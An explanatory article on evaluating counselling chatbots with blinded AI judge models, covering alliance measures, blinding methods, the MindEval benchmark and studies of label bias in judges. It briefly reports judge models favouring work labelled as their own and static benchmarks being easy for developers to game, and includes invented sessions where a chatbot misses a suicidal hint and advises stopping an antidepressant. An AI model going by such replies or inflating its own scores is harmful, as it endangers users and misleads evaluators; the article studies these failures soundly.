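# Blinded AI judges for therapeutic dialogue: design, reproducibility, and validity for rapport and safety

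## What is graded, who grades it, and why the grader is blinded

Counselling chatbots are language models that hold supportive or therapeutic conversations in text. To compare them, researchers collect conversations, often with another language model playing the person seeking help (a simulated client), and score the chatbot's replies. Clinicians can do the scoring, but teams increasingly use a separate language model, the judge model, which follows a rubric (a set of written criteria with a scale). Before scoring begins, the researchers remove anything that names the chatbot being tested (the graded model). This practice, called blinding, has a long history in clinical trials.

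Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has stopped calling and that everyone would have an easier week if she herself weren't around. The chatbot answers that this sounds very lonely, that she deserves people who make time for her, and that it might help to write down a few things that went well that day. She thanks it and logs off.

The woman might rate the conversation highly because nobody else answered her that night and the reply was kind. A clinician reading the transcript would probably stop at her remark about not being around. It may have been a figure of speech or a first hint of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot never asked. A judge model with a rubric for empathy could well give the reply four out of five because it names a feeling and offers something to do. With a safety rubric that covers only dangerous content, the model could give it full marks. The woman and the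 clinician are both right, since she is judging how the reply felt and the clinician is judging what it left out. Whether the judge model's scores are right depends on what someone wants to conclude from them.

### Alliance and rapport

Most research on the relationship between client and therapist starts from a definition that the psychologist Edward Bordin published in 1979. He defined the working alliance as the two people's agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks for reaching them, together with the emotional bond between them. Rapport is the bond, in which the client feels understood, respected and at ease. In the invented exchange, rapport may be good while the rest of the alliance is weak, because nobody established what the woman wanted from the conversation and she never took up the suggested list of good things.

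The usual instrument is a questionnaire called the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short form has twelve statements, four for each part of the alliance, which the rater marks on a scale from "seldom" to "always" (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *CARE*, a system for predicting clients' ratings from transcripts). The client's and counsellor's versions differ only in grammatical subject. There is also an observer version for people outside the relationship. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, gave four of the inventory's bond items to a judge model, which scored rapport from one to seven.

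In *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance*, Igra, Lavidor and colleagues (2020) count more than thirty other questionnaires. Even the most popular ones share less than half their variance, so two studies that both report "alliance" may have measured noticeably different things.

Bordin's wording could include a chatbot. He described the alliance as being between a person seeking change and a "change agent", and thought it could arise outside therapy. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* takes this as a reason to consider the alliance for smartphone apps. Some of the items fit a chatbot less well. One in the observer version concerns whether client and therapist like each other, and it is hard to know how a rater should score whether the chatbot likes the client.

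### Client, therapist and observer

Psychotherapy researchers have long treated the rater's position as part of the measurement. *Planning of research on effectiveness of psychotherapy* (Fiske, Hunt and colleagues, 1970), which came out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguished three vantage points. Clients report what they experienced, and therapists know the client mainly from the sessions. Observers, who may be professionals or laypeople, work from recordings, tests or the client's behaviour outside the sessions.

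A client, a therapist and an observer can judge the same session quite differently. Li and colleagues describe a client who gave a low rating to a statement about understanding more clearly what to change. The counsellor had mostly helped the client to talk, and the client had said outright, "I still don't know what to do". An observer looking for good listening could have scored that session well. On average, clients rate the alliance somewhat higher than their therapists do. Igra and colleagues cite a plausible reason, which is that a therapist may compare one client with other clients, while the client compares the therapist with other health services.

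A judge model is always an outside observer, usually with only the transcript, so even its score on an item about trust is an estimate. If the client was simulated, there is no human client's experience for that estimate to match.

### Safety in a conversation

Safety requires a chatbot to avoid harmful replies, such as encouraging self-injury, confirming a delusion or advising someone to stop a medicine abruptly. It also requires the chatbot to respond properly to risk by noticing a possible sign of danger, asking about it plainly, and directing the person to help that suits the urgency. A chatbot that offers only pleasantries will do well on the first requirement but may fail the second badly, as in the exchange with the woman.

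*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judge models in healthcare, describes a scheme for grading answers to medical questions that has one category for inappropriate or incorrect content and another for missing content. The scheme also separates how bad a possible harm would be from how likely it is. In counselling, a missing response may only become an omission with time, since the chatbot might have come back to the remark three messages later if the woman had stayed. Proportion matters too, because giving a crisis number after every mention of sadness would satisfy a crude checklist but would probably drive people away.

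Both demands concern the conversation. What happens to the woman afterwards is a further question, and the transcript stops when she logs off.

### Why therapy researchers blind their raters

Recording therapy sessions lets outside observers assess them. The psychologist Carl Rogers was the first therapist to record sessions and offer them for study, while at Ohio State University, according to the Online Archive of California's *Rogers (Carl R.) Collection, 1902-2022, bulk 1955-1989*. Decades later, Fiske and colleagues still thought the therapist's own rating was perhaps the most common single measure of outcome. They wanted methods that would limit the bias from a therapist's commitment to the patient, the treatment and the theory behind it.

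Clients have their own reasons to slant their answers. *Methods for Assessing the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1980), a chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, notes that they may want to make a certain impression or thank the therapist. It also describes an early remedy, in which some researchers trained clinic staff who took no part in a client's therapy to do the assessments "blind".

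Blinding means hiding from a rater who or what produced a piece of material, or which study condition it belongs to. In a drug trial, identical-looking pills can blind both patient and doctor. Psychotherapy has no equivalent, because patients know whether they are receiving cognitive behavioural therapy or are on a waiting list. The trial can still blind the outcome assessor, who collects or rates the results. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, found that 44 of 52 recent trials in leading journals reported doing so. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* notes that guidelines for good clinical practice require raters to be independent and impartial towards the treatment.

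Blinding the grader is meant to reduce observer bias. An assessor who hopes that a therapy works, and knows who received it, may interpret an ambiguous answer favorably. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled the available comparisons and concluded that trials without blinded assessors may overstate benefits. Most of that evidence is of low certainty, but comparisons within the same trial are somewhat more reliable and support the same conclusion.

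Psychotherapy researchers call this kind of hope allegiance, meaning a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is superior. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 comparisons of treatments and measured allegiance from the researchers' publications, their colleagues' ratings and their self-ratings. Together the three measures explained 69% of the variance in outcomes.

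Later evidence points to a smaller effect. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) used 30 meta-analyses to compare trials with and without an allegiant author, typically someone who had developed the therapy or trained its therapists. The odds ratio favouring the therapy was about 1.3 times as large in trials with an allegiant author, but they found no significant difference for cognitive behavioural therapy.

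Such a correlation also doesn't prove that anyone's judgement was wrong. Some researchers argue that people deliver a therapy better when they believe in it. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to trust one's own methods and advises against interpreting it as deliberate bias.

Blinding the rater addresses only one of the ways allegiance can affect a result. A team that favours one therapy can still train the rival therapy's practitioners poorly or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and no assessor can correct for that. Similarly, a company testing its own counselling chatbot can hide the chatbot's name from the judge model but still choose the simulated clients, the rubric and the competitors.

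The outcome assessor in a clinical trial usually asks about symptoms and never sits in on the therapy, though O’Keeffe warns that clients can still reveal their treatment by mentioning ideas they learned in it. A judge model, by contrast, reads the treatment itself, in a transcript half written by the model being graded. Even with that model's name deleted, the judge can see its style and the length of its replies. Such clues to the graded model's identity are called identity leakage.

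### How language models became judges

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference answer. This is of little use in counselling conversations, where there are dozens of decent ways to answer a client. Human raters can handle that variety, but they are slow and expensive.

In 2023 several groups tried language models instead. One method, G-Eval, had GPT-4 write out steps for applying the criteria before filling in a form with its scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study and used the now-standard name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng and colleagues reasoned that models like GPT-4 should reproduce human preferences fairly well because developers had trained them on human feedback. They checked this against expert votes and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors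 put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer before learning the chatbots' names. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters about as often as the voters agreed with one another.

Zheng and colleagues described three ways to use a judge model: it can choose between two answers, score a single answer, or grade with a reference answer at hand. Pairwise choice becomes unwieldy with many chatbots, since ten make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Single scores avoid this problem but are likely to shift when a different model does the judging, so a four out of five for the woman's conversation means little unless the judge is named.

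AI judges can save a lot of time. Genovese and colleagues cite a study of health-record summaries in which the judge model took 22 seconds per evaluation and physicians took around ten minutes. Chen and colleagues chose a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to score 243,407 turns of therapy dialogue, partly because of cost. At half a minute per turn, a single human rater would need about 2,000 hours to score them once. But human raters are still needed to check whether the judge model's scores are good. In another project that Genovese and colleagues review, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about patients, which were then used to check an automated fact-checker.

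Labels can bias a judge model, even though it has no career interests or loyalty to a school of therapy, which were the original reasons for blinding graders. Zheng and colleagues found that an early Claude model preferred an answer because it had the label "Assistant A". A familiar product name might have the same effect.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the same person or someone else repeats it, provided the thing measured has not changed. It is valid to the degree that its result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. If the first centimetre of a tape measure has broken off, everyone who measures an 80-centimetre shelf with it will get 81 every time. The tape is highly reliable, but anyone who uses it to order a board will get the wrong length. An undamaged tape would give the right length, but that would still not be evidence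 that the shelf can bear the weight of the books.

The first thing to check in a judge model is run-to-run reliability, meaning how closely its scores match when it grades the same conversation again. Chen and colleagues had their judge score every turn three times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. Zheng and colleagues met a similar limit when they added a few worked examples to GPT-4's instructions to make it less sensitive to the order of two answers. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy. The meaning of "reliability" varies, though. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares locally run judge models with human raters, evidently uses the word in its title to mean more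 than repeatability.

A benchmark can therefore give the same score on every run and still be wrong. If the safety rubric covers only dangerous content, the judge model may give the woman's conversation full marks in all of a hundred runs. There is little reason to expect such errors to be equal for all chatbots, and unequal errors can change the ranking. If a judge model mistakes warm phrasing for good care, chatbots that write warmly will gain on those that ask blunt and necessary questions, and a second run will produce the same wrong ranking.

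## From simulated client to benchmark score

A chatbot's place in a ranking depends on many decisions that researchers make before the judge model scores anything, and on a few more when they combine the scores. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name whose code, prompts and human ratings are all public, so outsiders can follow the whole process. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues work at Sword Health, which was developing its own counselling models and, as Pombal explains in *Inside MindEval*, had no good way to tell whether those models were improving. A team of clinical psychologists helped design every part of the benchmark.

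### Writing the client

A script first draws the client's attributes from a large pool. They include demographics, profession, living situation, personality, conversation style, sleep, attitude to mindfulness, and the severity of any depression or anxiety. Some draws depend on others, so the script never has a single person living with a spouse.

The attributes alone produced caricatures, such as an anxious lawyer who always sounded ominous and a grieving widow who spoke in mournful paragraphs. The team therefore had GPT-5 Chat write each client a four-paragraph life history, from childhood to the reason for seeking help now. The instructions required symptoms to develop over time and severe symptoms to disrupt several parts of the client's life. Pombal credits this backstory with the largest single gain in realism.

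The attributes and backstory then go into the prompt of the model that plays the client, along with instructions to write short messages, avoid polished self-analysis, and feel free to disagree, deflect or disengage. For the main results, the team used 50 clients, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5. About half have severe symptoms. This share reflects the team's sampling choices, not the rate in a real population.

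### The session and its score

The graded model receives a short description of its role and a summary of the client's demographics and symptoms, but not the backstory or the rubric. It still starts with more information than a public chatbot would have about a new user.

Each session opens with "Hello." from the client and runs for 20 more turns, so the graded model writes ten replies. The session stops then, even if the conversation hasn't reached a natural end. Trials with people playing the client suggested that a session of this length takes about 20 minutes.

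The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 6 on each of five axes. In the rubric, 1–2 means serious problems, 3–4 means acceptable with notable limitations, and 5–6 means exceptional. The designers wanted the top scores to be rare, because even good human therapists seldom meet every description at that level.

| Axis | What it covers | Range of the 12 models' averages |
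|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct use of therapeutic knowledge, matched to the client's needs | 2.18–3.79 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Boundaries, respect, inclusiveness | 2.31–4.58 |
| Assessment and response | Understanding the client and adapting to what the client says | 2.28–3.67 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Building and keeping a collaborative relationship | 2.28–4.03 |
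| AI-specific communication quality | Wordiness, stock phrases, excessive hedging, invented details | 1.75–3.11 |

The final score is a plain average. If $s_{ik}$ is the score of session $i$ on axis $k$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{50 \times 5}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_{ik}.$$

Every axis has the same weight, so a chatbot can make up for a point lost on clinical accuracy by gaining one for less wordy prose.

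### How closely the clients resemble people

To test the simulated clients, the team hired ten psychologists to play clients from 20 of the profiles in 25-minute text sessions with a chatbot. They sampled 432 client messages from these sessions and had GPT-5 Chat write as the same clients at the same points in the conversations, once with the full MindEval prompt and once with each of three reduced versions. One version left out the style rules, another left out the profile, and the third contained only a one-sentence description of the role.

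The researchers converted every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and style. They then used t-SNE to plot the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Messages from the full prompt were closest to the psychologists' messages, at an average distance of 40.48, and covered much the same regions. Without style rules, the model wrote almost ten times as much as the humans did. With only the one-sentence role, it sometimes slipped out of the client role and wrote like a therapist. The full prompt also performed best with other client models and with a second embedding model.

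This is decent evidence that the full prompt beats the three alternatives, but weaker evidence that the clients are realistic. The distance of 40.48 has no natural unit, and t-SNE keeps close neighbours together at the cost of distorting longer distances, so the number doesn't measure how human a message is. The psychologists were also acting as clients, without having the clients' problems themselves. They know what clients tend to say, but people who seek help from a chatbot may write quite differently from professionals who imagine doing so.

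The test also compared single messages, so it could miss behavior that is implausible over a session, such as a simulated client recovering from years of depression in ten messages. Most importantly, similar wording is weak evidence of how the client would react to a bad reply from the therapist, and a benchmark needs those reactions to be believable.

### The results for twelve models

No model averaged 4 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 3.83, followed by GLM-4.6 with 3.76, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 3.68 and GPT-5 with 3.60. The smallest Qwen model came last with 2.16. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is little help in choosing a chatbot now, but some patterns in the scores are relevant to how the benchmark works.

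Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Gemma 3 scored 3.43 with 12 billion parameters and 3.35 with 27 billion. Both versions scored below GPT-5 overall but above it on AI-specific communication, so a team that cared mainly about that axis would have ranked them above GPT-5. The psychologists who read a separate set of sessions complained of wordy replies and chatbots that supplied solutions without asking clients for their own ideas.

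When the team told the graded models to keep each reply under four sentences, the average score went up, although the highest scores fell and the lowest rose. This is some evidence that the judge was not simply rewarding length. Scores were up to 5% lower for clients with severe symptoms.

When GPT-5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated client, 57 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve models kept their order and nine reversed. Changing the client also meant running new sessions, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the reversals. Either way, the order of neighbouring models in the table is unreliable, though the broad division between the top and the bottom is more reliable.

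### Fixed transcripts and fresh sessions

MindEval uses the same simulated clients for every graded model but generates new sessions for each one. Other benchmarks give every model the same stored dialogue, ending with the user's latest message, and the model writes only the next reply. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health selection from OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, works this way.

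Fixed conversations allow a clean comparison because all the models respond to the same words, and clinicians can write criteria for that exact situation. But they don't test how the client would react to the graded model's own earlier replies. A model whose second message would have annoyed the client still gets a cooperative client at the ninth, because another assistant wrote the second message in the stored transcript. Pombal and colleagues add that static tests are easier for developers to game and harder to update.

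In a fresh session, the graded model helps create the conversation it is graded on. This is much closer to counselling, but two chatbots with the same client may end up discussing different things. A chatbot that asks about the client's mother will probably have a harder conversation than one that recommends breathing exercises. The judge sees only the conversation that took place, and may give the safer choice a better score.

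Reusing the same simulated clients limits this problem. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test in which 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Transluce argues that repeating the same profiles permits controlled comparisons, whereas no two real users have the same conversation. But repeating a profile controls only the client's starting point, so researchers have to rely on large numbers of sessions to even out the differences that develop afterwards.

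The two designs can complement each other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has one section on the fixed conversations of MentalHealthBench and another on benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has a section on each.

### Replies, turns and whole sessions

Fresh sessions also make it possible to grade more than one reply. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* argues for this because tests of isolated questions or single turns fail to capture how counselling adapts as it goes on, and so may overestimate a model's competence and miss safety failures. Yang, Fu and colleagues similarly criticise static question-and-answer formats, and they also criticise benchmarks that measure only one dimension.

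MindEval provides some evidence for this view. Its scores fell considerably on all five axes when sessions ran for 40 turns instead of 20, a decline that tests of single replies could not have shown. Part of the decline may come from the measurement, since a longer transcript gives the judge more chances to find fault.

A team that has whole sessions must still decide whether the judge scores each turn or the whole conversation. In the study of therapy dialogue described earlier, Chen and colleagues scored every turn. Turn scores can show where a session went wrong, but they may penalise an omission that the chatbot corrects two messages later. A single score for the session avoids that problem, but it doesn't show which replies lowered the score.

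MindEval's scores are also absolute, meaning the judge rates each session by itself. Pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, suits fixed conversations because both answers respond to the same message. With fresh sessions, the judge would have to compare two conversations that may have diverged widely. Pairwise comparison also does not measure how good either chatbot is, so one would still win if both overlooked a suicidal remark.

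The MindEval team needed an absolute scale to conclude that even the best model fell short of 4, but that conclusion also depends on the judge. Pombal reports that GPT-5 tended to give high scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro low ones. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the spread of its scores was most like that of the psychologists' scores. It also agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. The choice of judge had less effect on the order of the models. Of the 66 pairs of models, 60 kept their order with GPT-5 as judge and 57 did with Gemini.

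### Ratings and weighted criteria

MindEval's judge applies the same five broad scales to every session. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and measuring success with broad, predefined criteria. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, has separate criteria for each conversation.

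*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026), an outside study of medical benchmarks, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 expert-written criteria, a little over four per conversation. About 39% of the criteria are penalties, which subtract points when the reply does something wrong.

Dixit and Hosseini graded replies to these conversations with the instructions that OpenAI had written for HealthBench. A judge model decides, for one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. Let $p_j$ be the points for criterion $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

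$$\frac{\sum_j p_j m_j}{P^+},$$

where $P^+$ is the sum of all the positive points. A reply that earns nothing and incurs a penalty would get a negative score. Some benchmarks cut such scores off at zero, and from there on any further harm costs nothing.

Four models scored between 18% and 28% when judged by two open models, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash. The judges were two of the four models being graded, and both ranked all four in the same order. Across the study, pairs of judge models agreed closely on the yes/no verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). That agreement does not validate the grader, which would require comparison with clinicians' verdicts on the same replies.

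When criteria are written before grading, much of the clinical judgement goes into writing them, so it matters who does it. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for crisis support, has 6 to 20 criteria per task, each with a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted 4,613 criteria. Clinicians left only 531 of these unchanged and added 1,731 of their own, which suggests that they did much more than approve the model's work. A team can also mix general and specific items, as in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations.

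The wording of a criterion can change the score even when the reply stays the same. In MentalHealthBench, 609 criteria ask for "at least one of" several things. Suppose such a criterion is worth six points and lists three good behaviours. A reply with one of them earns all six points, but it would earn only two if each behaviour were a separate criterion worth two points. Grouping has the opposite effect on penalties, because a single lapse incurs the whole deduction.

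Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria in this way and had the same judges grade the same replies again. On HealthBench Professional, another OpenAI benchmark, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by as much as 15.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. In MentalHealthBench, where more than half of such criteria are penalties, most scores rose, by less than two points. The order of the models stayed the same on both benchmarks. Bundling therefore matters more for judging whether a chatbot is good enough than for choosing between two. The original wording may also be right, since sometimes one good response is all a client needs.

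A missing criterion is harder to deal with. An error that no criterion covers doesn't lower a chatbot's score. When Dixit and Hosseini had GLM-5.3 Flash check the benchmark for flaws, it flagged 64% of the conversations as missing a criterion they needed. A second model agreed with it only moderately, so the figure is rough.

### The same session scored twice

In an invented session, a man has slept badly since his divorce and mentions that his antidepressant makes him foggy. The chatbot responds sympathetically, asks how long this has been going on and suggests that he get up at the same time every day. It then advises him to stop taking the antidepressant for a couple of weeks to see whether his head clears. Stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse. A competent counsellor would have told him to speak to whoever prescribed it.

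On MindEval's axes, a judge might give the session 2 for clinical accuracy, 4 for ethical conduct, 5 for assessment, 5 for the relationship and 4 for communication. The mean is 4.0, higher than any of the twelve models' averages. If the chatbot had sent the man to his doctor, clinical accuracy might have been 5 and the mean 4.6. The dangerous advice therefore lowers the session's mean by 0.6 points, but it lowers an average over 50 sessions by only 0.012, about a sixth of the gap between first and second place in MindEval's table.

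The same session could have the following weighted criteria, also invented:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the strain of the divorce and the lost sleep | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks how long the sleep problem has lasted | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Suggests one manageable step for better sleep | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Tells him to consult the prescriber before changing his medicine | +8 | No | 0 |
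| Encourages him to stop the medicine on his own | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| **Total, out of 20 available** | | | **2** |

The session now scores 10%, whereas a chatbot that gave the right advice would have scored 100%. The error lowers the average over 50 sessions by 1.8% of the scale, compared with about 0.24% under the five-axis mean. The weighted criteria make the error's effect seven or eight times as large, but a reader who sees only the final average still cannot find the error.

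The 10% also depends on what the authors foresaw and how they set the weights. A penalty of 3 points would have produced a score of 45%. If they hadn't thought about the tablets, the list would have ended after the third criterion and the chatbot would have scored 12 out of 12, though a judge with a broad scale for clinical accuracy could still have objected.

One remedy is to cap the score. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated environment for psychiatric encounters, the rubric for clinical notes limits the score if an essential element, such as the risk assessment, is missing. Its judges also start from the top level and work down until the evidence fully supports a score. If MindEval capped sessions containing dangerous medical advice at 2, the man's session would get a 2 however kind the rest of it was.

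Another remedy is to publish more than the average. *DistressBench* gives a separate score for each of its seven dimensions, and Transluce reports how often each model showed each of 14 behaviours. Nine good sessions can offset a dangerous one in an average score, but a rate still counts the dangerous session.

A summary score can hide large differences between models. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on desirable and undesirable behaviours in simulated conversations. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart on desirable behaviour, but 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour. The ranking changed with the weights, so two teams with the same transcripts could rank different models first if one team gave more weight to harm.

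### When the client is too agreeable

Under any scoring rule, the judge can grade only what happens in the session, and much of that depends on the simulated client. The psychologists who rated MindEval sessions noticed that the clients shared very openly and consistently accepted suggestions, and one found the client "too easy to work with". The map of embeddings was consistent with this, since the psychologists had written most of the messages in the region of short, guarded replies, where a client accepts or refuses in a few words.

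An open client makes the chatbot's questions look better than they are, because the history comes out whatever the chatbot asks. A compliant client makes its advice look better than it is by accepting it. In the invented session, a compliant client would thank the chatbot and promise to stay off the tablets. A real client might answer that he tried that last spring and ended up in hospital. The chatbot could then correct itself or insist, and the judge would learn something important either way.

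The relationship axis is probably affected most. Therapists expect some ruptures, moments when the client feels misunderstood or pulls back, and repairing them is part of the work. One of the psychologists wasn't sure that any of the sessions had contained a major rupture. If two chatbots differ mainly in how they handle an angry client, a benchmark without angry clients will give them similar scores.

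An early version of the rubric had an axis for safety and crisis management, but its scores barely varied. The models playing client and counsellor either behaved safely throughout or refused to continue, sometimes because of their providers' restrictions. The team dropped the axis and excluded imminent self-harm and threats to others, so a high MindEval score is not evidence that a chatbot can handle a crisis. The uniform scores do not show that the chatbots were safe either, since clients who never put them under pressure would have produced much the same result.

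Stricter instructions do not easily solve the problem. When the MindEval team put too many restrictions on the simulated clients' style and presence, the clients fell into a few fixed habits, such as never sharing anything or always writing one sentence. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude when they want support to make its simulated users more realistic. Few other teams have access to similar information.

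## What blinding hides and what still leaks through

Once a team has its transcripts, it must decide what the judge may know about them. A benchmark such as MindEval needs to hide which model wrote the replies. It can't hide that the counsellor is an AI, because one of the judge's five axes is about AI-specific communication. A study that compares chatbots with human therapists has to hide whether each counsellor is an AI or a human. A company that tests one chatbot with and without a new safety instruction has to hide the study condition, meaning which version produced each session.

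The study condition is sometimes impossible to hide. If the new instruction makes the chatbot ask directly about suicide, the judge has to see that question in the transcript because the company wants it scored. The company can still avoid telling the judge which sessions it expects to be better.

### A blinding procedure

A careful team could work as follows:

1. Delete the names of models and companies from the transcripts, file names and metadata, including the client's messages, since a client may write "thanks, ChatGPT". Replace self-descriptions such as "as an AI language model" with a neutral marker. Convert headings, bold type and unusual punctuation to plain text. Treat every transcript the same way and keep the originals.
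2. Give each transcript a random code, and draw new codes for every comparison.
3. Shuffle the order of the transcripts for each rater. If the rater chooses between two replies, present the pair in both orders.
4. Leave the key to the codes with someone who does not analyse the scores. The analysts decide on exclusions and statistics, and calculate the results by code, before they see the key.
5. When the scoring is finished, ask the raters who they think wrote each transcript and how sure they are.

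A chatbot's description of itself can include safety information, as when it tells the woman that it is an AI and cannot call an ambulance. The marker should therefore replace only the words "an AI" and leave the rest for the judge to score.

Changing the code names between transcripts matters most for human raters. Someone who has read eight long-winded sessions by "Counsellor K" will expect the next one to be long-winded too. One Japanese study ran this risk by keeping the same code names throughout. A judge model that receives each transcript separately has no memory of earlier codes, but the same problem arises when several transcripts share a prompt.

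Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, followed much of this procedure when they had 54 clinicians rate replies to five invented patient messages in an internet-based therapy programme. Each message had one reply from a psychologist and one from the language model Llama 3.1 70B, and every clinician saw the ten replies in random order. The four psychologists who had written replies also took part, but the researchers discarded their ratings of their own replies and of the AI replies to the same messages.

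The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies. Both figures are needed because a rater who always answered "human" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The two figures average 71%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the blinding was only partly successful.

Two details of the design may have contributed. The question about the author was on the same page as the quality ratings, which may have prompted clinicians to look for clues as they rated. A translator also put the psychologists' Danish replies into English, whereas the model wrote in English. Translation may change how a reply reads, whoever wrote it.

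A guessing test also cannot show why a rater guessed correctly. Some clinicians may have noticed a clue to who wrote the reply, while others may have liked a reply and assumed a person wrote it.

### The same words under different names

Researchers can measure a label's effect by showing raters identical text with different labels. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write ten short blog posts each. The same models then judged all thirty posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false ones. Gemini picked its own post as the best 45% of the time without labels, 11% when its posts were labeled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's.

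False labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but they shifted ratings of qualities such as coherence by no more than 12. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten topics. The labels were also real product names, so a preference for "Claude" could mean that a judge favours its own work or just that it associates the name with good writing.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by removing both the names and the writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7 without labels. For each judge, the researchers paired sets of its own with other models' sets that it had scored almost equally. They then presented each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another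 language model".

Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of who had chosen the set, and all ten judges gave higher scores with that label. For comparison, the first and fourth models in MindEval were 0.23 points apart on a six-point scale. The effect was smaller when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

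A label that says only "human" or "AI" can also change ratings. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people and eight judge models rate their trust in answers to health questions. The people's ratings averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labeled human and 3.67 for answers labeled AI. All eight models also gave higher ratings with the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

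In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) got a different result for judge models. They asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments. People rated comments with faulty reasoning 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as written by a human and 2.53 when they were labelled as written by an AI, but the models' ratings barely changed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were judges in both experiments, so the difference may come from the task. A reader can check for a fallacy in the text itself, whereas trust in a health answer depends partly on who gives it. Rating rapport is probably more like rating trust than rating logic.

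Experiments show that labels also affect how people judge therapy material. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes a study in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology read three transcripts from human therapists and three from a customised ChatGPT. When the researchers hid the source, the students rated ChatGPT higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. They still preferred ChatGPT's text when the researchers swapped the labels and presented it as human. Once they learned the true sources, they preferred the human therapists. Dolan reports the direction of these changes but not their size. The order of the phases may also have affected the results, since by the last one the students had already read the texts and been misled about their sources.

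Other studies do report effect sizes, usually as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Jain, Pareek and Carlbring compared blind and informed ratings of replies about mental health. Knowing the source raised the ratings of human replies by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations and left the ratings of AI replies almost unchanged. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.27 and of reliability by 0.28 compared with an AI label, but did not affect ratings of how easy the advice was to understand. Tone of voice does not seem to override the label either. Blake, Berman and Solomon, in *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, played 300 people two recordings with identical content, both by human therapists. The listeners rated the therapist labelled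 human as more empathetic and credible, and expected that treatment to be more successful.

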